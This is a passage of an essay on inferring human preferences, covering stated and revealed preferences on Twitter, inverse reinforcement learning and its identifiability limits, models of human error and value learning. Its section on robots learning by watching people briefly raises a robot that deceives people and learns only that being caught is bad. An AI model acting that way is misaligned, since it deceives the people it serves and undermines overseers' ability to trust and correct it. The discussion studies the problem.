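Infante and colleagues grant that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest, and we can know that they would rather pay less without looking for an inner agent. Romeo and Sam are also easy cases, since each would have acted otherwise on learning one fact. The smoker, a harder case than these but easier than Joe, says he wants to stop, and he regrets each packet. He has therefore supplied the standard by which buying cigarettes is a mistake. An economist who corrects his choices by that standard relies on what he says as well as on what he buys.

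### What Twitter users wanted

Social-media companies apply revealed preference on a large scale. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many researchers who design recommender systems assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

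One way to check this is to ask the users. Their answers are called stated preferences, and researchers have begun to compare stated and revealed preferences in language models too. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, which the participant would have seen without the algorithm. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and most of their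 analysis.

They measured differences in standard deviations, one being roughly the typical spread of answers about the chronological tweets. The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each, and readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17. Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because a platform presumably wants its users to come back.

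Participants wanted to see the algorithm's selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's selection less than the chronological one, by 0.18. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm serves users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, particularly about politics.

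These effects are small, and the first favours the algorithm. If people's engagement showed nothing about what they want to read, the algorithm would hardly have matched a list drawn entirely from accounts they had chosen to follow. The audit also didn't record which tweets its participants would have clicked on, so the contrast with engagement depends on Twitter's experiments on other users. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Still, the result for political tweets is what we would expect if people often stop to read things they would not choose to be shown.

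Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing people more from their own. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find some civil ones by political opponents that people would be glad to read.

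### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that results like these would persist even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness. Critics often blame advertising, since a platform earns more when people stay longer. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may kindly refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away, though refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

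Their model gives each user two sides. The impulsive side reacts to the current post, and the thoughtful side decides whether the visit is worthwhile. After each post, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. With probability p, a post catches the impulsive side and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. A post that the thoughtful side wants is worth v on average. Viewing any post, wanted or not, means giving up whatever else the user could have been doing, which is worth W.

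On these assumptions, a user will read an average of 1/(1 − q) posts that the thoughtful side wants and p/(1 − p) that it doesn't. The expected value of a visit is

$$\frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{p}{1 - p}\,W$$

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, and the platform tries two different changes to its feed.

| | q | p | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Length of visit | Value of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
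| Original feed | 0.90 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More tempting posts | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More lasting interest | 12/13 (about 0.923) | 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |

Each change lengthens the average visit from 11 posts to 14. If the platform measures only the length of visits, the two changes will look equally successful, even though the first removes most of the benefit users got from the site and the second makes them better off.

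If the platform keeps making its posts more tempting, visits grow to about 15 posts, and then the user stops coming. Once p passes five sixths, a visit has negative value, and the user's thoughtful side foresees this and does not open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this to people who publicly delete their accounts after being among the heaviest users. These people's behaviour would have looked like growing enthusiasm until the day they left.

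Infante and colleagues could fairly object that the thoughtful side is another inner rational agent. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat its preferences as the person's actual ones, and the model contains no argument for doing so. Someone who enjoys an aimless hour online may not be divided in this way, even if others say they should regret it. But the main lesson holds whichever side is the real user. Visits of the same length can come from people in very different conditions, so the platform needs other information, such as a survey of even a few users, to tell them apart.

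### In defence of behaviour

Asking people what they value isn't enough either. You can say you want to read more foreign news without giving anything up, whereas the shopper gave up money for her coffee. If you then scroll past every article about other countries for a year, your stated preference begins to look empty, and a feed full of such articles wouldn't do you any good.

People also like to give answers that flatter them, or that they think are expected. Brown sincerely believes that she champions diversity and would say so in a survey, but she keeps hiring white candidates, so her colleagues would learn more about her values from her hiring record. People may also not know enough about what they are asked. Sam might have said that wasabi sounded delicious before trying it, but Sam's reaction to one spoonful would be better evidence.

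The influences that distort choices also affect survey answers. Infante and colleagues mention evidence that people judging their satisfaction with their lives give more weight to whatever aspect they happen to be thinking about. A question about political tweets might have a similar effect. Participants in the Twitter audit had to consider each tweet in turn, say how angry it made them, and then decide whether they wanted more like it. People rarely read a feed this way, so participants may have answered more thoughtfully than usual, or they may have given too much weight to the anger they had just been asked about.

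Ranking by stated preference is not always fairer than ranking by engagement. In the audit, it would have shown people fewer tweets from their political opponents. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did, and suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate. If that is right, some users who want fewer posts from the other party are reporting a value they really hold, whether or not it is attractive.

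A person's behaviour can support what they say they want, even when they usually act otherwise. The smoker may leave his wallet at home so that he can't buy cigarettes, and someone who spends three hours a night on social media may pay for a program that blocks it after nine o'clock. These are also choices, and they involve giving something up. An observer who only counted cigarettes or minutes would see them as a few strange exceptions to a strong preference. An observer who asked why the smoker had left his wallet at home would probably learn more from that one morning than from a month of his purchases.

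## Inverse reinforcement learning: the diner who stops for a doughnut

A woman sets off for lunch by the shortest road to a vegetarian café. The road passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in and has a doughnut instead. Evans and colleagues use this example to test methods of inferring what people want. Her route suggests that she was heading somewhere else, which a receipt for the doughnut would not show. But a learner can use the route as evidence only if it has some account of how people change their minds along the way.

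### Ng and Russell's problem

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts. The world consists of states, such as being at the corner or in the café. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to other states with known probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. R(s) is the reward in state s, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy.

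A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the test for this in a few lines. If the policy picks action a₁ in state s, then for every other action a,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a_1)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

In words, the chosen action must lead to states at least as good, on average, as any other action would. V is given by V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Each observed choice therefore constrains R, but many reward functions usually satisfy all the constraints.

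Suppose the diner stands at a corner between the doughnut shop and the café, and nothing after lunch matters. If she goes to the doughnut shop, the test requires only that R(doughnut) is at least R(café). Rewards of 5 and 2 pass, and so do 5 and 4.99, and −1 and −50.

Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy the inequality. If R is zero everywhere, V is zero everywhere, so both sides are zero whatever she does. This reward function fits what she did, but it would have fitted just as well if she had gone to the café or stayed at the corner.

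A learner therefore needs another rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list many such rules and point out that none is guaranteed to recover the true reward.

### Payments that cancel out

Ruling out the zero reward doesn't help much, because anyone can alter a reward function without altering the behaviour it produces. The standard method is potential-based shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add a payment to every move from a state s to a state s′:

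$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the doorstep of the doughnut shop has a potential of 10, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The diner now receives 9 for stepping onto the doorstep and loses 10 for stepping off it. If she leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the moment she arrives, which cancels the gain. If she stayed on the doorstep for ever, she would lose 1 at every step, and those discounted losses would also add up to 9. Either way, she has no new reason to approach the shop or avoid it. As Rolland and colleagues put it, raising the reward in one period and lowering it in the next makes no difference in the long run.

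So her walk is equally consistent with an ordinary diner and with one who is thrilled to reach the doorstep and miserable to leave it.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change the diner's preferences. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe the problem as ill-posed because rewards that fit the same behaviour may lead to different behaviour in new circumstances. If a price rise takes 1 off the value of doughnuts, a diner with rewards of 5 and 2 will keep buying them, while a diner with rewards of 5 and 4.99 will switch to the café.

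More varied evidence can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that a learner can recover the reward if it sees people act on the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues give a checkable condition for such evidence under which the learner recovers the reward exactly, apart from a constant added to every state. But the learner can't do this, however many people it observes, if the environment contains something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather; the diner's choices about lunch won't show how much she may hate rain.

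These results all assume that the learner knows how people get from rewards to actions.

### Seventy-three doughnuts in a hundred lunches

Real people don't choose the same thing every time, so most methods allow for noise. The usual rule, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of an action depend on how good it is:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Q(a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. β sets how closely the agent's choices follow rewards. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the best action.

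Suppose the diner has a doughnut at 73 of 100 lunches and eats at the café for the other 27. Under the rule, the ratio of these frequencies is e^(β × gap), where the gap is the value of a doughnut minus the value of the café. Since 73/27 is about 2.7, roughly e, β times the gap must be about 1.

| Assumed β | Value of a doughnut minus value of the café | Predicted share of doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
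| 2 | +0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | +1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | +10 | 73% |
| −1 | −1 | 73% |

With β = 1, she prefers doughnuts by 1. With β = −1, she tends to choose what she values less, so she prefers the café by 1. Another thousand lunches would make the 73% estimate more precise, but every row would still fit it equally well.

The rows with a positive β differ only in how strong her preference is. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with the wrong positive β will still rank all policies correctly if its other assumptions are right. A negative β reverses the ranking. It would be a strange assumption about everything a person does, but it is less strange for a smoker at a kiosk or a diner outside a doughnut shop.

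### Any values whatsoever

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat the planner, p, as a function that takes a reward function, R, and returns a policy, p(R). A planner and a reward function are compatible with a person if p(R) is the policy the person follows. The paper also assumes that the learner knows this policy perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching.

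Even then, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the person's policy.

That planner seems contrived, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then compare pairs like these.

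| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the diner in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Plausible: plans fairly well but gives in to nearby temptations | Prefers the café to the doughnut |
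| The plausible planner, but trying to minimise reward | Prefers the doughnut to the café |

However long the program for the plausible pair is, adding a short instruction to run its planner on its reward function produces the diner's policy. A few more lines can then turn that policy into any of the first three pairs. For the rational pair, those lines define a reward of 1 if the action matches the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and a planner that takes the action with the highest reward. So those three pairs can't be much longer than the plausible one. The same reasoning works if we start from the shortest compatible pair, so the three must be among the simplest explanations.

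The last pair in the table is even easier to build. It takes two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward function, and they cancel. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish the diner's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that the plausible pair is much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to state how irrational people are and in what ways. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an opposing argument, so the account would have to take a position on matters the policy leaves open.

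The proof depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character, but they would have to know the right answer first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares explanations that make all the same predictions with two physical theories that no data could distinguish. An engineer could use either theory and build the same bridge, but an assistant that orders lunch for the diner would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. It would send doughnuts if it accepted the rational pair and keep them away from her if it accepted the anti-rational one, and the indifferent pair would give it no grounds for sending anything.

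Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a simpler version of the argument. A machine is programmed only to press one button until somebody presses a switch marked X, and then to press another button until somebody presses X again. The machine might want to press the first button, and X might work like coercive brain surgery. It might always have wanted to press the second, and X might free it from social obligations. Or X might change which button gives it pleasure.

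A commenter asks why we shouldn't just say that the machine has no preferences, and compares it to a pen that stops writing when you click it. That seems right about the machine. Armstrong replies that random considerations also sway many human values, which is true, but people do a great deal besides. Another commenter suggests that a reward function really applies to an agent only if the agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the one that scores best, as a chess program does. On that view, the diner's behaviour can't be enough, because we also need to know how she arrived at it.

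### A planner that is slightly wrong

Working methods avoid the anti-rational pair by assuming that people are more or less sensible. Skalse and Abate ask how accurate this assumption has to be.

Their 2023 paper has one fairly permissive result. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still find a reward function with the right best policy if, in every situation, the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. The pattern of noise can otherwise be quite different from the one the learner expects. But the result doesn't cover people who usually choose wrongly, as our diner does at 73 lunches out of 100 if she values the café more. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no protection against any error of this kind.

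None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor either. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies alike, to 1, for a reward function and its negative. It proves that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which the paper describes as very large.

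The doorstep payments help show how a tiny mistake can do this. If we raise the doorstep's potential to 10,000, then for someone with a discount factor of 0.90, arriving adds 9,000 and leaving subtracts 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000. The payments cancel, so a learner that assumes 0.90 will treat the reward functions with and without them as equivalent. For someone with a discount factor of 0.91, arriving still adds 9,000 but leaving subtracts 9,100. Walking past the shop would lose her 100, far more than any lunch is worth to her, so she would cross the street to avoid it. A larger potential would have the same effect with a smaller error in the discount factor.

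This result is about the worst case. A sensible programmer would rule out any reward function that makes a doorstep worth 10,000 lunches, and Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one isn't among them. They still think the results are a serious challenge to anyone who wants to learn people's preferences this way, because nobody will ever have an exact model of how people behave. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future, for example, vary widely.

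### Modelling the mistakes

The obvious reply is to build the mistakes into the planner. Evans and colleagues do this for false beliefs and inconsistency over time.

They model the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which values a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they will prefer the $100.

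The same thing can happen on the way to lunch. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 to the diner and lunch at the café is worth 10. The doughnut shop is three steps from where she starts, and the café is two steps further on.

| Where she is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5/4 = 1.25 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 5 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

The diner sets off for the café because she prefers it to a doughnut, but at the shop door the doughnut looks better and she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive, meaning that she expects her later self to rank the options as she does now.

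Beth has the same tastes and discounts in the same way, but she correctly predicts her own choices. Evans and colleagues call such an agent sophisticated. Beth knows that she will stop for a doughnut if she takes the short road. If a quieter road reaches the café in six steps, lunch by that route is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, which is more than the doughnut's 1.25, so she takes the quieter road. She plans around her weakness, as the man with the windfall could have done.

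The learner starts with many possible diners, who differ in what they want, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. It calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed walk, then uses Bayes's rule to find which diners are most probable. From a walk like our diner's, it infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, or she wouldn't have set off that way, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut. With the numbers above, if we already know that a doughnut is worth 5 to her, lunch at the café must be worth between 7.5 and 15.

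In another test, the data were three lunches. The diner ate at the doughnut chain twice and once walked the long way round to the café. A learner that ignored inconsistency over time would infer that she prefers doughnuts and would have to treat the long walk as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, and a higher probability when they set it to assume less noise.

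Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people saw the diner choose the café at two earlier lunches, then rated explanations of what she did next. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or, when she took the long way round, avoided it.

In a second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one. They gave other kinds of explanation more often. For example, the diner who ended up with a doughnut might not have known about a nearer branch of the same chain, or might have liked this branch better. The diner who took the long way round might have been looking for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. The three most plausible kinds of explanation for each walk were the same for the learner and the people.

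Finally, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them thought that the diner preferred the café. That is close to the learner's 59%, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the people may have been evenly split. Still, the result suggests that many of them weren't just counting doughnuts.

These figures show only that the learner interprets behaviour roughly as people do. They don't measure its accuracy, because the diner was a character on a grid and had no preferences for the learner to get right. Evans and colleagues themselves say that the field needs some other standard.

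### What makes it a mistake?

At the start of her walk the diner prefers the café, and at the door of the shop she prefers the doughnut. Evans and colleagues take her real preference to be the one that remains once they remove the discounting, which favours the café by 10 to 5. But her behaviour on the walk doesn't show that the discounting should be removed. Someone could say that her real preference changes as she walks, because she likes doughnuts more when they are close, just as Joe in the cafeteria may want cake more when it is at the front of the counter.

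Armstrong and Mindermann would call removing the discounting a normative assumption. They use the term for assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observation could supply. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

A reader of Armstrong's essay on the two buttons proposes a fairly weak assumption, that people learn. A toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket puts the cricket in its mouth and cries. By the fiftieth time, it reliably picks the cupcake and smiles. It seems reasonable to infer that the cricket was a mistake, and that Sam's spoonful of wasabi was too. By this test, a mistake is something people stop doing once they have had the chance to learn. Unfortunately, the test gives the wrong answer for the people we were worried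 about. The smoker has had years to learn from his cough and still buys a packet every morning, so by this test his smoking isn't a mistake.

His regret is better evidence, but only if we take it at face value. The learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof treats his complaints about smoking as more behaviour to explain, and it can explain them as the output of an anti-rational planner in a man who enjoys smoking. We reject that explanation because we assume that people who say they regret something usually do, and we should be willing to let a machine assume this too.

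That is more or less Armstrong's own answer. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People constantly judge that someone else is angry, or drunk and not thinking straight, and their judgments agree far more often than chance would predict. So they must share many assumptions, and Armstrong suggests extracting these from people and giving them to the learner.

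One commenter objects that working out how people infer each other's values is no easier than working out the values. Armstrong agrees but thinks neither task is hopeless. The commenter also points out that people can be wrong about each other, and would not want a machine to act on their present opinions.

The second point seems to me more serious. In Huckleberry Finn's town, everyone agreed about what counted as a weakness. A learner that took its list of mistakes from the townspeople would have treated Huck's protection of Jim as Evans and colleagues treat the doughnut. It would have corrected for the lapse and concluded that Huck really wanted to turn Jim in, and Huck would have agreed. Agreement isn't always a sign that people are right, though shared assumptions may be good enough for choices about lunch, where people have plenty of experience and little reason to deceive themselves.

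### Looking inside the agent

Two agents can behave identically but reach their decisions differently, so another option is to examine how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money, or she may be in love with him and want to flatter him by losing.

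Suppose Alice runs on a program that we can read. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. She calls in both versions, but she seems to want money in the first and Bob in the second.

In practice, we could watch how Alice responds when Bob asks her to dinner. Armstrong replies that this relies on what we already assume about people. An agent could in principle love Bob and always behave like someone who wants his money. We rule out such an agent because no human being is like that.

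We also need assumptions to read the program. We have to trust that a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning really represents that. A brain has no labels, so someone has to work out what its parts represent.

In the comments, Armstrong says he would look for the partial models people build of situations, real or imagined, in which they mark some outcomes as better or worse. He calls such a model, together with its marks, a proto-preference, and he would combine a person's proto-preferences into an overall set of values. A commenter finds this the most promising approach to value learning so far, but lists several problems. Neuroscientists can't yet find these models and may still be unable to in ten years. Also, when you imagine what a friend would enjoy, your brain contains a model of the friend with its own marks, and somebody has to decide that those marks are not yours.

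One could also define a person's values as the goals of the planning parts of the brain, on the ground that goals are harder to fake than words. This would at least explain why the diner set off for the café. But people can plan for goals they would disown, as when someone schemes for months to impress people whose opinion they claim not to care about.

These proposals come closer to the deliberative standpoint than a record of someone's lunches does, because what an agent marks as better or worse when thinking through its options seems similar to what it counts for and against them. If a scan showed that Huck marks outcomes as worse when Jim suffers in them, it would support Arpaly's view that he cares about Jim. But a scan of Moran's patient would help her no more than her therapist's report did.

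### Inferring values from other values

Most of what people value never shows in their behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. Few people have had the chance to run away from one, yet we can be confident that a stranger on another continent would not want one in their bedroom. We infer this from other things the stranger presumably values, such as staying healthy.

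De Font-Reaulx thinks a machine could do the same, because people value many things for what they lead to. On this account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Having flu would be worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If she gets nothing else out of the vaccination, it is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

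Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding. It could not then infer that she wants to avoid flu, and it might keep offering her injections after she had become immune. A learner that represents why she values the vaccination can infer what she would want in situations where it has not observed her.

This also bears on what counts as a mistake. If a person values one thing as a means to another and is wrong about the connection, we can identify the error without deciding what is worth wanting. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health, a belief our smoker doesn't hold. He leaves open whether a machine should help that person smoke.

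Such a learner would at least produce something a person could discuss. "You want the vaccination because you want to avoid flu" gives Miriam's reason, and she can say whether it is right. But chains of reasons end. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume, who observed that a man who exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, can give no further reason for hating pain. The learner must again infer the values at the end of the chain from behaviour, and it needs a planner to do so.

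*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead starts with a list of named values and gives each its own reward function. A learner first works out what each value means in practice by comparing how well different courses of action serve it. It then infers how much weight a particular person gives each value, and adds up the weighted rewards to predict what that person will do.

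The paper tests this in simulations of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. A driver's weights are hard to learn when the values are correlated. If the fastest road is also the most comfortable, a driver who cares only about speed and one who cares only about comfort will both take it.

People would probably find a list of weighted values easier to recognise than a single reward function, because it uses words they use themselves. They could also object to it, which is an advantage. But the method assumes that values are the main guide to behaviour. That may be true of a simulated driver, but a real one may take the slow road out of habit, and a learner that doesn't allow for habit could wrongly infer that the driver cares a lot about the scenery. Recognising a value also isn't enough to show that someone holds it, since the man with the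 puritanical upbringing would recognise chastity at once.

### At the door of the doughnut shop

These methods could get much better. With data from enough situations, a decent model of people's mistakes and some evidence of how they think, a learner might describe what the diner values more accurately than her friends could. No proof in this section rules this out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that her values can't be identified from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, but people have always used more than that to understand each other. Engineers may well find a way to identify her values well enough for most purposes.

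Suppose they have solved it, and her phone buzzes as she reaches the shop door. The message says that she values lunch at the café more, mainly for her health, and that she is about to buy a doughnut. Both statements are true, but the forecast that she will buy a doughnut is no reason to buy one, just as the gambler's record was no reason to bet.

The remark about her health is more useful, because it might remind her of something she stopped thinking about when she smelled the sugar. But the reason against eating the doughnut is its effect on her health, which would be the same if no program had ever inferred that she cares about it. She may also disagree, perhaps because it is her birthday or because she decided on the way that she has been too strict with herself lately. The learner might have predicted that as well, but she would still have to work out whether it was a good enough reason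 to go in.

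## A robot that learns by watching people

A robot that watches people learns about them, and it still has to decide how it should behave. The diner's situation was different because the message on her phone was about her, so it was up to her what to make of it.

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI systems modelled on the human brain, described the difficulty, which he called the "1st-Person Problem". Developers can easily find a video in which Alice deceives Bob and label it "deception". After enough of these videos, a robot might reliably recognise deception and rate it as bad. But it would have learnt that it is bad for Alice to deceive Bob, when the developers wanted the robot itself not to deceive anyone.

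The developers could instead label the robot's own actions as good or bad. Byrnes thinks this would work but is dangerous, because they would have to catch the robot deceiving someone before they could mark the deception as bad. The robot might also learn only that getting caught is bad.

### Spiders and flies

One reader asked why a robot that has a good model of deception, and then learns that it is quite similar to Alice, wouldn't conclude that its own deception is bad too. Byrnes replied that there is no contradiction in thinking it bad for Alice to deceive Bob but good for me to deceive him. He also doesn't want the robot to treat the two cases alike. A robot that disliked deception wherever it occurred might interfere whenever one bystander lied to another, and he would rather it didn't care about those lies at all.

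The reader then suggested that intelligent agents may naturally learn to put themselves in someone else's place, and mentioned some vaguely remembered experiments on crows. Byrnes replied that understanding another creature's point of view is different from changing one's own goals as a result. Even if he thinks it's good for spiders to eat flies, he can imagine being a spider chasing a fly without wanting to eat one himself. The reader agreed and added that most AI systems wouldn't want ice cream after watching a person enjoy some.

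The spider example shows that approving of what someone else does is not the same as wanting to do it. It is good for a spider to eat flies because spiders live on them, and that reason doesn't apply to Byrnes. But it is bad for Alice to deceive Bob largely because of what it does to Bob, who would be just as badly misled if the robot deceived him. So a robot that knew why Alice's deception was bad, and treated that as a reason, would have a reason not to deceive Bob. But it would have much the same reason to stop Alice, so the harm to Bob doesn't explain why people who value honesty usually feel a special responsibility for their own lies.

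The robot might also know why deception is bad without treating that as any reason not to deceive. Similarly, an anthropologist can describe a taboo in detail, and predict who will be shocked when someone breaks it, without feeling bound by it.

Learning about other people's feelings may make a learner care about them. Beren Millidge argues for something like this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), which says that mammals respond to others' emotions as if they were their own because of how their brains learn, and that evolution didn't have to add this response separately. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, using the example of tofu and feta. The two can look alike on a plate, but someone who has tasted both can easily like one and not the other. Similarly, a learner could notice that your stubbed toe resembles its own and still care only about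 its own.

Even if Millidge is right about mammals, a robot might not learn in the same way. Millidge also points out that empathy does not guarantee good behaviour, since most people have it and people have still fought wars throughout history.

### Wanting her fed and wanting to eat

Suppose a robot watches the diner walk to the café and correctly infers that she wants lunch. It could copy what she wants in several ways.

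| How the robot copies her wish | What the robot then wants |
|---|---|
| As a wish about her | That the diner gets lunch |
| As a wish about oneself | To get lunch |
| As a wish about anyone who fits a description, such as "hungry people on this street" | That everyone who fits the description gets lunch |

Philosophers call an attitude *de se*, Latin for "of oneself", if a person would naturally express it with "I" or "me". Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives the example of someone who sees a man with ink on his collar and thinks "his collar is stained", without realising he is looking in a mirror. He already has a belief about himself, but he won't check his own collar until he thinks "my collar is stained". Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, notes that writers on *de se* attitudes often discuss the idea that these attitudes have a special connection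 to action.

David Lewis and Roderick Chisholm held that a person in such a case wants to have a certain property. On their view, the diner wants to be someone who has lunch. If the robot copied that desire exactly, it would also want to be someone who has lunch, and it might compete with her for the last table.

*On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto* asks what would happen if developers copied human values that refer to the people who hold them. Many human values seem to be of this kind, such as caring about one's own children or one's own town. People also care far more about humans than about other animals. If they do so because humans are their own kind, a robot that copied the value as "care most about my own kind" would care most about robots.

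One commenter there thinks inverse reinforcement learning avoids the problem, because a system that watches a person try to get a cookie will learn that the person wants one, but won't want one itself unless someone does extra work to make it. That seems right about the standard methods, which attribute the inferred reward to the person observed. But the commenter sees a risk in vaguer plans to have a machine learn human values and then want the same things.

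The reply is that knowing "she wants a cookie" is not enough. The robot also needs to know how hungry she is, whether the cookie is good for her and why she wants it, or it will keep bringing her cookies whatever happens. A robot that understood her values this well but kept them separate from its own would sometimes have to promote values it disagreed with, which, according to the reply, a rational agent probably could not do.

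People fairly often help others get things they would not choose for themselves. A vegetarian nurse may help a patient order the beef, because the nurse cares about the patient and the patient wants beef. According to a comment under *where do selfish values come from*, a selfish value, in the usual sense, is concern for a particular individual's welfare, and another agent can consistently have that concern too. The nurse could not carry out every wish the patient might have, but the difficulty in those cases would be moral.

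### A game with one person's reward

This suggests that an assistant only has to serve the values it learns, not hold them, which is probably the best reply to the objection to value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who didn't want their robot to take on a person's desire for coffee as its own, turned the idea into a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and choose their actions, a^H and a^R. Both then receive the same reward,

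$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

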